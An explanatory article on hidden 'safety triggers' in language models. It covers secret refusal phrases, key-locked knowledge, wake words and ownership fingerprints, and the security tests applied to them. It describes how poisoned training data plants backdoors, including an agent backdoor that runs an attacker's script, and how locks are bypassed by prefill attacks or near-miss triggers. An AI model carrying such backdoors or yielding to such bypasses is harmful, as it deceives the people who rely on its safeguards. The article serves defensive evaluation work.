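# The security of hidden safety triggers in AI models

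## What a hidden safety trigger is

A hidden safety trigger is a signal that makes an AI model, or the software that serves it to users, switch to a behaviour meant to protect someone. Researchers have proposed using such triggers to force a refusal, unlock restricted knowledge or prove who made a model.

Some companies sell access to a language model and let customers fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own examples. A customer who uploads harmful examples can make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, proposed that the company add a few safety examples to the customer's data, each beginning with a secret phrase of random tokens (the word fragments a model reads). After fine-tuning, the company's servers add the same phrase to the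 start of every request without showing it to the customer. In a test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, 11 such examples reduced the share of harmful questions that the model answered without refusing from 94.91% to 3.64%.

The phrase works only because training has tied it to refusing. Security researchers use the term "backdoor" for this kind of link between a rare input and a behaviour the model does not otherwise show. For most of the history of backdoor research, the person installing the backdoor was the attacker.

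### How training installs a backdoor

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, a benchmark of protective backdoors, write the intended result as a rule with two branches:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{when } A(T,x)=0\\ U(x) & \text{when } A(T,x)=1\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f(x)$ is the ordinary model's output, and $g(x)$ is the backdoored model's output. $T$ is the trigger. $A$, the activation mechanism, returns 1 when the input contains $T$ and 0 otherwise. $U$, the utility function, is the triggered behaviour, such as a refusal, an unlocked answer, or a line naming the model's maker.

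To get there, the trainer assembles two sets of examples. The clean set pairs ordinary inputs $x_c$ with ordinary answers $y_c$. For the triggered set, the trainer adds $T$ to clean inputs and pairs each result $x_f$ with the answer $y_f$ that $U$ prescribes. Training then searches for weights $\theta$, the adjustable numbers inside the network, that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_c),y_c)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{triggered}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_f),y_f)\big]$$

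The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's output is from the example's answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over a set. The clean term penalises departures from normal behaviour, the triggered term penalises failures of the trigger, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Without the clean term, the model would probably learn to behave the triggered way all the time, with or without the phrase. In the fine-tuning defence, the customer's harmful examples help to supply the contrast between prompts with the phrase and prompts without it. Wang and colleagues point out that these examples pair harmful questions with harmful answers and lack the secret phrase, which may strengthen the link between the phrase and refusing.

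Training a hidden trigger takes few examples. Li and colleagues used 200 clean and 200 triggered examples per behaviour on four open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, or weights. On two of the four, 10 to 20 triggered examples were enough for nearly perfect activation. In the formula, $A$ is a yes-or-no test, but a trained model contains no separate test that anyone could inspect, only weights whose combined effect approximates one. The approximation can fail. For example, Gemma-2-9B showed the access-control behaviour on 82% of the inputs that contained its trigger. Li and colleagues call the behaviours deterministic, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

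### From road signs to language models

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2013 paper by Geigel, but the usual reference point is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a study of image classifiers. *BadNets* considers a user who pays an outside firm to train a network and gets back one with an extra rule in it. Because the user has fixed the architecture, the attacker cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and merge its output with the classifier's. The same weights have to both classify images and detect the trigger. Poisoning the training data, by adding triggered images with false labels, was enough to make them do both.

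For handwritten digits, one trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of the image. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the network assigned the attacker's label to more than 99% of images with the trigger. For road signs, the trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, and the network classified over 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the trigger, so a user who tested it on clean images would have had little reason to reject it. The trigger still had some effect after the network was retrained on Swedish signs, when accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones.

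By 2018 Adi and colleagues had used backdoors to help owners identify their models. The owner trains the model on some odd pairs of input and label that no other network would produce. To support a claim of ownership, the owner can later send those inputs and show that the model returns the matching labels. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as using the backdoor as a secret key to claim ownership. Much of the literature calls the result a watermark, but "fingerprint" is clearer for a secret question and answer trained into a model, because "watermark" can then be kept for a hidden pattern in the model's output.

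Language models can also have backdoors, and the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024 found that these can outlast safety training. It remained unclear how much of the training data an outsider would have to control to plant one. Earlier work had assumed a fixed percentage, which for a large model means an impractical quantity of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the clean text. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish when they saw the trigger. 100 documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter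 model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones an attacker needed.

The figure of 250 is specific to that experiment. Gibberish is a very simple behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a harder behaviour, getting a model that runs commands on a computer to download and run an attacker's script. In a single training run with a rare string as the trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents produced the behaviour on only 1.4% of prompts, even though one success in 32 tries was enough for a prompt to count. Poisoning 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents,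 produced it on an average of 10.5% of prompts over three runs. The rate was 92.7% with the same amount of poison when the trigger was instead ordinary file paths containing a company's name.

An outsider also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final corpus. Getting 250 documents in would therefore take comments on roughly 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

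A company installing its own safety trigger faces none of these obstacles, since it controls the data. The poisoning results still matter to the company because somebody else may be able to install a second trigger in the same model, and tests on clean prompts would not reveal it.

### Where a trigger can sit

A trigger in a model's weights is copied along with the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without limit, watch its internal activity and retrain it, and the maker cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. But nobody, including the maker, can read the trigger in the weights the way they could read a line of configuration. Changing it requires more training or editing the weights directly. A trigger can also be something other than a string of text. Krčo and colleagues used one person's natural voice as the trigger, and a speech recognition model produced the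 planted output on 90.2% of that speaker's recordings and 1.7% of other people's.

Serving software can perform a similar function with a line of code. The server compares incoming text with a stored string and, on a match, returns a refusal or ends the session, regardless of what the model would have produced. The operator's engineers can read the rule, log each time it is triggered, and replace the string without retraining the model. Users can see only the rule's effects. The rule is not part of the weights, so it doesn't apply when someone downloads them and runs them elsewhere.

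The fine-tuning defence combines the two. The link between the phrase and refusal is in the weights, but the phrase is in the provider's software, so the customer can neither see it nor leave it out. If the weights leaked, whoever obtained them could run the model without the phrase and have the unsafe version.

With a watermark, the signal is in the output. The system that generates a text or image leaves a statistical pattern in it, which a detector can look for later. Google's SynthID is one such scheme. The provider controls generation as long as it alone runs the model, but anyone who receives the output also has the signal it contains, and can rewrite or crop the output even without being able to read the pattern.

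### Access, and what can go wrong

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes the two in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy also sorts attacks by the attacker's goals and knowledge.

A claim that a trigger is secure means little unless it specifies the attacker. Many real attackers have an intermediate level of access, and *Position* (Li and Kim, 2026) examines three protective designs that each assume a different attacker. A model that releases restricted knowledge only to people with a key assumes an outsider who has black-box access but no key. A fingerprint has to work against someone who took the weights and may have fine-tuned them. The fine-tuning defence assumes a customer who supplies training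 data but can't control what the server adds to a request.

An attacker might find, imitate or suppress a trigger of any design. These attacks correspond reasonably well to failures of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the categories long used in computer security.

Finding the trigger is a loss of confidentiality. An outsider who recovers the key to a model's restricted medical knowledge also gains access to that knowledge. Imitation damages integrity, the assurance that a signal means what the checker takes it to mean. A rival who learns a fingerprint's question and answer could commit forgery by training them into an unrelated model, which would then falsely pass the ownership check. Suppression is a loss of availability, because the protection is missing when somebody needs it. For example, a thief's fine-tuning could erase the fingerprint before the owner runs the check.

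The categories overlap in practice. Li and Kim classify bypass (access to the protected content or behaviour without the required key) as a failure of integrity, and unintended refusals as failures of availability. An attacker who has found a refusal phrase can cause all three kinds of damage. For example, if the attacker pastes the phrase into a web page, an assistant that reads the page will mistake it for a genuine safety signal and stop working for an honest user.

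### Kerckhoffs's principle

Every one of these designs keeps something secret, and in cryptography that should be the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs published this rule in 1883 as one of six requirements for military ciphers. As Petitcolas puts it in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, a system's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. An enemy will eventually get hold of the machine, and a key is much easier to replace than a machine. Kerckhoffs also required that correspondents be able to change the key at will, which *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* describes as often forgotten in modern systems.

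The security of a learned trigger can appear to depend only on a secret key, as a cipher's does. Wang and colleagues published their method and relied only on keeping the phrase secret. They built the phrase from random tokens because users might guess a meaningful sentence and then train against it. But a trained model's weights contain whatever recognises the phrase, whereas a cipher's algorithm contains no trace of its key. Publishing the weights therefore reveals something that the phrase has shaped. In the road-sign network, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was in the picture.

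How many inputs will set off the hidden behaviour depends on the training, so a designer has to measure it. Hu and colleagues wanted a broad trigger, and found that file paths absent from the poisoned documents set off the behaviour almost as often as the ones in them (92.0% against 92.2%). Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models mostly did not respond to strings that only resembled the trigger. Replacing a trigger is also harder than replacing an ordinary key, because a new phrase requires new training and every copy already in circulation still responds to the old one.

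Some work on learned triggers relies on a different kind of secrecy. *ROSE* (2022), a paper on marking networks, notes that "security" has meant two things in this field: that an attacker cannot estimate the key, or that an attacker cannot tell the model contains a mark. Kerckhoffs's principle allows only the first, because it assumes the attacker knows the full design. Li and Kim observe that backdoors attract designers because they are easy to install and hard to detect or remove without the trigger. They still want the field to drop the label "positive backdoor" and to presume any protective claim insecure until standard tests support it. They do not mean to replace cryptographic access control, which critics say would give stronger guarantees. They argue that people will adopt triggers anyway as a lightweight extra layer, so somebody has to find out where triggers fail before they go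 into use.

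## Choosing a trigger design or a different safeguard

The right design depends mostly on who will hold the trigger and what the attacker can do. Researchers have proposed triggers for providers that host a model, users entitled to restricted answers, organisations that rent a customised model, and publishers that release model weights.

### A secret prefix against harmful fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues call their fine-tuning defence BackdoorAlign, though Li and Kim call it SafeTrigger. The provider keeps the secret phrase in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's message. The attacking customer supplies training data but does not run the training.

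In the main test, the customer uploaded 100 harmful examples, and the provider added 11 safety examples, one for each category of harm in the benchmark. A simpler defence would add the same 11 examples without the phrase. The table compares the two defences by attack success rate, which here means the share of harmful questions that got a reply with no refusal wording.

| Model | Before the attack | Attack, no defence | 11 plain safety examples | 11 examples with the secret phrase |
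|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.27% | 94.91% | 34.91% | 3.64% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5.45% | 75.64% | 60.00% | 14.91% |

Plain examples can work on Llama, but it took 300 of them to bring the rate down to 4.73%. The phrase matters both in training and in use. When Wang and colleagues left it out of requests to the defended model, the rate rose to 26.18%. Putting it in front of requests to a model trained on plain examples barely helped, leaving the rate at 33.09%.

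The model doesn't start refusing harmless questions, even though the server adds the phrase to every request. Wang and colleagues explain that the original model already refuses harmful questions, and a few examples are enough to tie that behaviour to the phrase. Refusing harmless questions would be new behaviour, which 11 examples are too few to teach. Scores on general knowledge tests were about the same with and without the defence.

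The advantage is smaller in more realistic conditions. Wang and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 ordinary dialogue-summarising examples, as a customer with a real task might. The attack succeeded on 72.00% of questions with no defence, 22.55% with plain safety examples and 10.55% with the phrase.

### A key that unlocks restricted knowledge

In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) wanted one model that would answer restricted questions from qualified users, such as a licensed doctor asking about prescription drugs, and refuse them from everyone else. Authorised users place a key, a string of 10 random tokens, in the system prompt. The attacker has neither the key nor the weights.

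The training method is direct preference optimisation, which takes two answers to the same question and makes one more probable relative to the other. For a restricted question $x$ with the key $k$ in front of it, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{f_\theta(y_w\mid k,x)}{f_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid k,x)}-\beta\log\frac{f_\theta(y_l\mid k,x)}{f_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid k,x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer to favour and $y_l$ is the answer to disfavour. $f_\theta$ is the model in training, $f_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. With the key, $y_w$ is a detailed answer and $y_l$ is a refusal. Without the key, they swap. For public questions, $y_w$ is always the helpful answer.

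Liu and colleagues tried this on medical knowledge, using about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors from an online forum, and on knowledge of 200 invented authors, 20 of whom they made restricted. Because the authors were invented, the models' earlier training could not have covered them, so they first trained the models on all 200 and then trained the lock.

With the medical lock, 99.67% of the answers Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave were ones it was allowed to give, and it gave every answer it should have. Answer quality with the key was 92.5 out of 100, compared with 91.8 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

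For the invented authors, the first of those figures was almost as high, at 98.88%, but a model with no lock would score 90.91% because most of the test questions were ones it was supposed to answer. Calculated from the published scores, the share of restricted questions that the models answered without the key was 11% for Llama-3 (about 43 of 400), 17% for Llama-2-7B and 1% for Llama-2-13B. In the medical test, it was less than 1% for all three models.

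Liu and colleagues also tried wrong keys of 5, 10 and 20 random tokens, ten of each length, and report that the models refused every restricted question. This is hard to reconcile with the answers the models gave without a key. The test is also weak because nobody would attack by guessing keys at random when Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ of the right length. A more plausible attacker would word the question so that the model answers without a key, and Li and Kim's later re-test found that this often worked.

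Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design is limited to one fixed key and two levels of access. Since all authorised users share the key, a leak by any of them means retraining the model with a new key.

### Wake words for a rented model

*Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) aims to protect against stolen API keys, the credentials that software uses to call a hosted model. When an organisation fine-tunes a model on a provider's platform with private data, anyone who steals its key can question the model freely. The paper proposes a wake phrase containing the model's name, which the organisation's users put at the start of each question. It assumes that the thief knows such a lock exists but does not know the phrase.

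To train the lock, the organisation puts the phrase in front of 90% of its examples and keeps their correct answers. It leaves the phrase off the other 10% and replaces their answers with refusals. No example has a correct answer without the phrase, because that would teach the model to work without it. This is the reverse of an ordinary backdoor, since the model refuses by default and is useful only when the trigger is present.

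Six open models answered few questions without the phrase, usually under 5% and at most 14.17%. GPT-4o mini, which Su and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, answered 1% of multiple-choice questions but 19.45% of medical dialogue questions. These rates must count any answer that isn't a refusal, although Su and colleagues define them as counting correct answers, because the unlocked models score 100% on the same measure while getting many questions wrong. Most models lost little accuracy, but Mistral-7B's fell from 50.74% to 36.25% on one set of questions.

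Wrong words that a password checker would have rejected could still unlock the model, and how often they did depended heavily on the wake word. When the wake word was an ordinary dictionary word, each of three synonyms unlocked the model on nearly every question, and two unrelated everyday words did so on 17% and 33% of questions. An invented name was safer, though one of three imitations still worked 99.81% of the time.

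It is also unclear how often a thief would have only one of the two secrets. An application that calls the model may well store the API key and the wake phrase in the same code. Su and colleagues list a disgruntled employee as a possible attacker, who might already know the phrase. Cancelling the stolen API key would usually be quicker than training a new lock.

### A fingerprint to prove ownership

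Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, designed a fingerprint for publishers that release their model weights. The design assumes an attacker who fine-tunes the released model on unknown data and passes it off as original work. The publisher keeps ten secret questions, made of scrambled text from several sources, and trains the model to give the same unusual answer to all of them. The training set also includes five ordinary examples for each secret question, for a total of 60 examples. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on this set takes less than a minute on one high-end chip.

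Xu and colleagues fingerprinted 11 models and then fine-tuned them as an attacker might, producing 51 derived models. Their best variant detected every fingerprint in all 51. However, it relies on a small add-on network that the publisher keeps private, and the check also needs part of the suspect model's weights. A thief who offers the model only as a paid service would not hand over those weights.

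For that case, Xu and colleagues trained all the model's weights and checked the fingerprint by asking the secret questions. At first, only 32% to 44% of the fingerprints on ten of the models survived fine-tuning. The researchers then wrote the secret questions as a more natural dialogue and trained the model to predict only the answer, not the scrambled text of the question. With these changes, every fingerprint survived in 11 of 12 combinations of model and fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning data often shares a few opening words with a secret question but almost never the whole question, so a link between the whole question and its answer is probably harder to overwrite.

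This version activates by mistake more easily. Questions resembling the secret ones produced the answer up to 35.7% of the time in one derived model, though the rate was zero in most derived models.

Xu and colleagues put three fingerprints into one model, one after another, and all three survived. They present this as a way for successive developers to leave their marks, much as open-source software keeps its earlier licences. But a thief could add a fingerprint too, and even with better training, nobody could tell from the model alone whose came first. Xu and colleagues conclude that ruling out false claims requires a trusted third party, which brings legal and practical difficulties.

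### What Backdoor4Good measured

These four designs were tested in different ways, so their scores are hard to compare. Backdoor4Good, which Li and colleagues released in March 2026, uses one protocol for four tasks: refusing harmful requests, answering in a set style, naming the model's maker, and unlocking medical answers. The models tested were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B.

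The benchmark's two main measures are the activation rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the intended behaviour, and the misactivation rate, which is the share of ordinary inputs that produce it by mistake. The activation rate was 100% in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The other two were both on Gemma, which scored 82% on medical access, as already mentioned, and 94% on style. The misactivation rate never exceeded 4%. Li and colleagues report an average activation rate of 97%, but the 16 results in their table average 98.5%.

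They also conclude that the triggers leave general ability intact, but the evidence for this is weaker. On one of the five ability tests, judging whether one sentence follows from another, every model scored exactly 0.50 on every task. Guessing would achieve the same score, so the test could hardly have detected any harm. On another, judging whether a film review is positive, Qwen's score ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 depending on which trigger it had learned.

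All four triggers worked together in Llama-3.1 and Qwen, but in Gemma the medical trigger became much less reliable. A designer who wants several triggers in one model therefore has to test them together.

Li and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a beneficial trigger is secret. They write that beneficial triggers, unlike malicious ones, are typically transparent and have a readable meaning. Elsewhere they describe a secret trigger key, and say that the model's owner controls the triggers and end users cannot see them. These statements could be reconciled if triggers were visible to auditors but hidden from users. Secrecy matters little for a style switch but a lot for access control, because a readable tag is easier to guess than random tokens. The benchmark does not test whether an outsider can guess a trigger.

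### The dispute over "positive backdoors"

Li and colleagues argue that a backdoor is a neutral mechanism, and that whether it is a threat or a safety feature depends on intent and governance. By governance they mean that the owner controls the system prompt and declares which triggers exist, and that auditors can check the model against the declaration. This view is reasonable for something like a style switch, which nobody has much reason to attack. But good intentions don't make a trigger hard to find or bypass, and Li and colleagues leave the auditing tools to future work.

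Li and Kim think the term "positive backdoor" suggests that a trigger is safe because its maker meant well, and they propose "Secret Alignment" instead. They want evidence on a trigger's effectiveness, side effects, persistence, cost, resistance to attack and risks in deployment before anyone presents it as a security control.

A fingerprint only requires the model to recall a fixed answer to a fixed question. With SudoLM, the model must judge whether a question is restricted and then whether the key is present, and it can get either judgement wrong. Li and Kim therefore expect simpler designs such as fingerprints to last better and interfere less with normal use, although a fingerprint can still misactivate or help someone make a false ownership claim.

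Some critics would go further than Li and Kim and refuse to legitimise backdoors under any name. Others think a good benchmark result is enough, since machine learning rarely offers proofs. Li and Kim reply that a trigger can pass a narrow test and still fail after more training or under hostile prompts. A harder objection is that they set no passing thresholds for their six properties, so a designer could test all six and still not know whether the trigger was secure enough to use.

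The third position is that access control belongs in cryptography and ordinary software. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends fixed rules outside the model wherever they can express the security requirement, because engineers can audit them and they don't depend on the model reasoning correctly under attack. Such rules can, for example, limit permissions or require human approval for irreversible actions.

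*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) supports this with an experiment on tools, the outside programs that a model can call. Three models received a list of allowed tools and an instruction to use no others, but they did not reliably follow it. The paper instead proposes a proxy, a program between the model and its tools that hides forbidden tools and blocks any call to them. The proxy works the same way with any model, as long as the register of tools and the system that issues credentials are secure.

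The best reply to this position is that outside software has access only to the model's inputs and outputs. *Permit* (2026) points out that such software usually filters whole documents or fields, which guarantees little about how the model uses the information it receives. Liu and colleagues add that an output filter may reject too much when the model has both public and restricted knowledge. If every draft answer contains some restricted material, the user gets nothing, even when public knowledge would have been enough.

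Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them without the outside software. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) say in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* that a key in the prompt is little help in this case, because fine-tuning on a few examples of the locked behaviour can bring it back. They instead use a key that lists which parts of the network to swap with one another. They train a model from scratch to work with or without the swap, then teach the private material only to the swapped version, while penalising changes to the unswapped, public version.

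A model with 180 million parameters recalled all 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it. Fine-tuning the public arrangement on half of the biographies revealed nothing about the other half, and 85% of the key worked little better than 5%. But the largest model had only 650 million parameters, and the method cannot lock an already trained model. El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof, and they found that the sizes of the weights partly reveal which ones the key moves.

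### A worked choice for a hospital

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant on its own servers for both staff and visitors, and wants only staff to get medical answers. It could train a key into one model, as SudoLM does, or check each user's login and send staff and visitors to different models.

If the hospital uses a trained key, it first has to decide who supplies the key. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025), a related design, lets either the user type the key or the server supply the user's role. If staff type it, thousands of people share one password. To withdraw the key from a nurse who leaves, the hospital has to retrain the model and tell everyone else the new key. Its logs also won't show who used the key.

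If the server adds the key after a login, those problems go away, but then it is the login that identifies staff. Visitors' questions still reach a model with all the medical training, and only a learned refusal keeps it from answering them. The published results for SudoLM on Llama-3 imply that the model answered about 0.5% of medical questions asked without the key. At that rate, 10,000 such questions from visitors would get about 50 answers, even if nobody tried to get around the lock.

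With separate models, the server uses the user's role to choose the model before either one reads the question, so no wording can give a visitor access to the medical model. Closing an account removes one person's access, and the logs record who asked what. Stolen passwords and wrongly assigned roles remain a risk, but the hospital already has to manage those for its patient records.

Liu and colleagues object that separate models cost more to train and maintain. The hospital can reduce the cost by using one base model with two adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system that uses exactly one adapter per request and falls back to the restricted one when the key is missing or malformed. A learned component inside the model chooses the adapter in that system, but the hospital's server could choose it based on the login,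 with a few lines of ordinary code.

Routing does not remove medical knowledge from the visitors' model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 81.2 on Liu and colleagues' medical test before any medical fine-tuning and 91.8 afterwards. The hospital would therefore have to train the visitors' model to refuse medical questions from everyone, and the model would still answer some. Those answers could give visitors general medical knowledge, but not the hospital's own protocols or patient records if these are only in the staff adapter's training data or in documents that the server fetches after checking the user's role.

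The hospital should choose the login check. It could still add a trained key to the staff model as a second layer, which the server would supply after login. If a software fault sent a visitor's question to the staff model without the key, the model would probably refuse. The second layer is worth having only if the hospital will retest it after every model update.

If the hospital gave the weights to an outside clinic that it did not trust, the login check would not go with them, and the clinic could remove a key-based lock by fine-tuning. The hospital would do better to keep the weights and give accounts to the clinic's staff.

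## Measuring missed, false and bypassed activations

The behaviour tied to a safety trigger can fail to appear when the trigger is present (a missed activation) or appear when it is absent (a misactivation). Someone without the key may also get past a lock (a bypass). A test has to count these failures separately, because a design can do well on one and badly on another. In work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Li and Kim did this for three of the designs described above: the instructional fingerprint, SudoLM's key for restricted knowledge, and SafeTrigger, the secret phrase against harmful fine-tuning.

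### Six properties, tested on Llama 2

Li and Kim judged each design on six properties. Effectiveness is whether the true trigger produces the intended behaviour, and harmlessness is whether the model keeps its ordinary abilities. Persistence is whether the trigger still works after further training. Efficiency is how much data and computing the design needs. Robustness is whether the trigger withstands altered inputs and deliberate attacks, so misactivation and bypass are both failures of robustness. Reliability covers risks that arise in use even when the trigger works, such as a rival's false claim of ownership. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* uses the same six names but limits reliability to the risk of false ownership claims.

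Almost all the tests used Llama-2-7B or its chat version, as the original papers had, so the choice of model does not explain any gap between the old and new results in those tests. Li and Kim started from the original code for the fingerprint and SafeTrigger. They found no official code for SudoLM and rebuilt it from the paper, so some of its poor results could come from the rebuilding.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so tests on it can check published claims about that model but cannot show how often a current model would misactivate or comply with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Li and Kim made a few checks on newer models. The fingerprint worked every time on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and SafeTrigger cut attack success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 94.7% to 6.9%. They did not repeat the SudoLM tests on newer models, so the bypass rates below come from a single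 model.

### The fingerprint responds to its template

To make the fingerprint, Li and Kim trained the model on eight secret questions that shared one answer. They added eight near-misses with a neutral answer to teach the model to tell near-misses from the secret questions. They also added 112 ordinary examples. All eight secret questions then produced the fingerprint. The table shows how often it appeared without a true secret. The template is the fixed wording around each secret.

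| Input | Trials | Misactivation |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 2,000 | 0.7% |
| A brief mention of a fingerprint | 2,000 | 1.4% |
| Random secret, similar template | 112 | 50.9% |
| Random secret, exact template | 112 | 47.3% |
| Similar secret, similar template | 8 | 100% |
| Similar secret, exact template | 8 | 100% |

The "random secrets" in the published examples are ordinary requests that any user might type. Placing one in the template produced the fingerprint about half the time. The "similar secrets" came from the same random generator as the true ones, and all of them produced the fingerprint, even though the training data included near-misses.

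The model had apparently learned to respond to the template more than to the secret. Li and Kim found some support for this in nine of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. These heads focused on the first word after the secret, whether the secret was true or false. Li and Kim compared only a few cases, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

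The 0.7% is 14 responses out of 2,000. Xu and colleagues had found one in 2,000 on the same base model and none on three others. The difference is too large to be chance, but the two teams trained the fingerprint differently. Longer training may also make leaks more common. When Li and Kim increased the number of passes through the data from three to eight, the rate rose only from 0.7% to 0.9%, which could easily be chance, but the phrase appeared 59 times instead of 17.

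Tests on ordinary requests would have missed most of this. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of malicious backdoors in three newer models, measured misactivation on 5,000 everyday queries. The rate was 0.8% to 1.2% for one-word triggers and 0.1% for five-word triggers. Longer triggers seem to reduce accidental activation, but everyday queries don't resemble the trigger, so these rates are weak evidence of what happens when someone has partly guessed it. *CTCC* (2025), which proposes another fingerprint, includes near-triggers in its false-activation test. Designers should go further and report the rates for near-triggers and ordinary inputs separately, since a combined rate depends mostly on how many of each the tester chose.

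The fingerprint persisted much better. All eight secrets still worked after further training on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of everyday requests and answers, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They also still worked after Li and Kim deleted the least important 20% of the weights and then trained on Alpaca. The fingerprint disappeared completely only when they deleted half the weights and retrained.

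That result may not carry over to newer models. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) put the same kind of fingerprint into Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B and fine-tuned each in six ways. They checked each model five times, counting a check as passed if at least one of eight secrets worked. The fingerprint passed all five checks in one of the 18 combinations of model and fine-tuning, and failed all five in ten. The researchers were promoting a rival method, and differences in training could explain part of the gap, but the Llama 2 result alone is not enough for a publisher to assume that a fingerprint will persist.

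### SudoLM's accuracy hides its bypasses

Liu and colleagues had reported 99.70% accuracy on Llama-2-7B for SudoLM's medical lock and 96.09% for its lock on 20 invented authors. The rebuilt versions scored 93.0% and 67.4%. Li and Kim then counted how often the models answered restricted questions without the key, first when asked directly and then under a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply.

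| Lock | Bypass, direct question | Bypass, prefill attack |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 0.27% | 45.73% |
| Restricted authors | 66.94% | 85.56% |

The medical lock held up very well against direct questions but not against attacks. Testing it with a larger number of direct questions would have made the 0.27% figure more precise without revealing this weakness. The medical lock also refused about 9% of the questions it should have answered. The author lock failed even without an attack.

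Training on more public questions reduced these wrongful refusals but led the model to give more forbidden answers. With three times as many public questions, recall (the share of permitted questions that the model answered) rose from 90.8% to 93.6%, while precision (the share of its answers that were permitted) fell from 99.9% to 97.9%. The forbidden share of its answers therefore rose roughly twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2.1%, although Li and Kim call the drop in precision slight.

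Further training did more damage. An owner who updates a model's general knowledge could easily cause it by accident, with no attacker involved. Li and Kim published accuracy, precision and recall, but not the bypass rate after this training. It follows from the other scores. If the test has $m$ questions that the model should answer for each one it should refuse, with precision $P$ and recall $R$, the bypass rate is

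$$b=\frac{m\,R\,(1-P)}{P}$$

The accuracy scores imply that $m$ was about 3 for the medical test and 19 for the authors test. After training on Alpaca, the medical lock had a precision of 76.13% and a recall of 90.35%. With $m = 3$, the model would answer 271 of 300 permitted questions and 85 of 100 forbidden ones.

| Lock | Further training | Accuracy | Implied bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | None | 93.0% | 0.3% |
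| Medical knowledge | Alpaca | 71.52% | 85% |
| Medical knowledge | Dolly | 85.99% | 35% |
| Restricted authors | None | 67.4% | 43% |
| Restricted authors | Alpaca | 70.76% | 74% |
| Restricted authors | Dolly | 78.85% | 83% |

The reported accuracy improved as the lock stopped working. As in the original test, a model with no lock would have scored well, in this case 95%. The implied 43% before further training is also well below the 66.94% that Li and Kim measured directly. It is unclear why the two figures differ, but both are far too high for access control.

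Recall counts any detailed answer as a success, even if it is wrong. With the correct key, the author lock gave accurate answers to only 42.5% of restricted questions, compared with 87.5% for a model with ordinary fine-tuning. Authorised users often got invented facts, and none of the access scores would detect this kind of missed activation.

### A customer can train against SafeTrigger

SafeTrigger worked about as well as its designers had reported, holding attack success to 5.45% after the customer's harmful training. Further training on Alpaca or Dolly raised it only slightly, to 8.0% and 7.27%. Li and Kim included the safety examples again in that further training. A provider could do the same, but the test doesn't show that the phrase would keep working without them.

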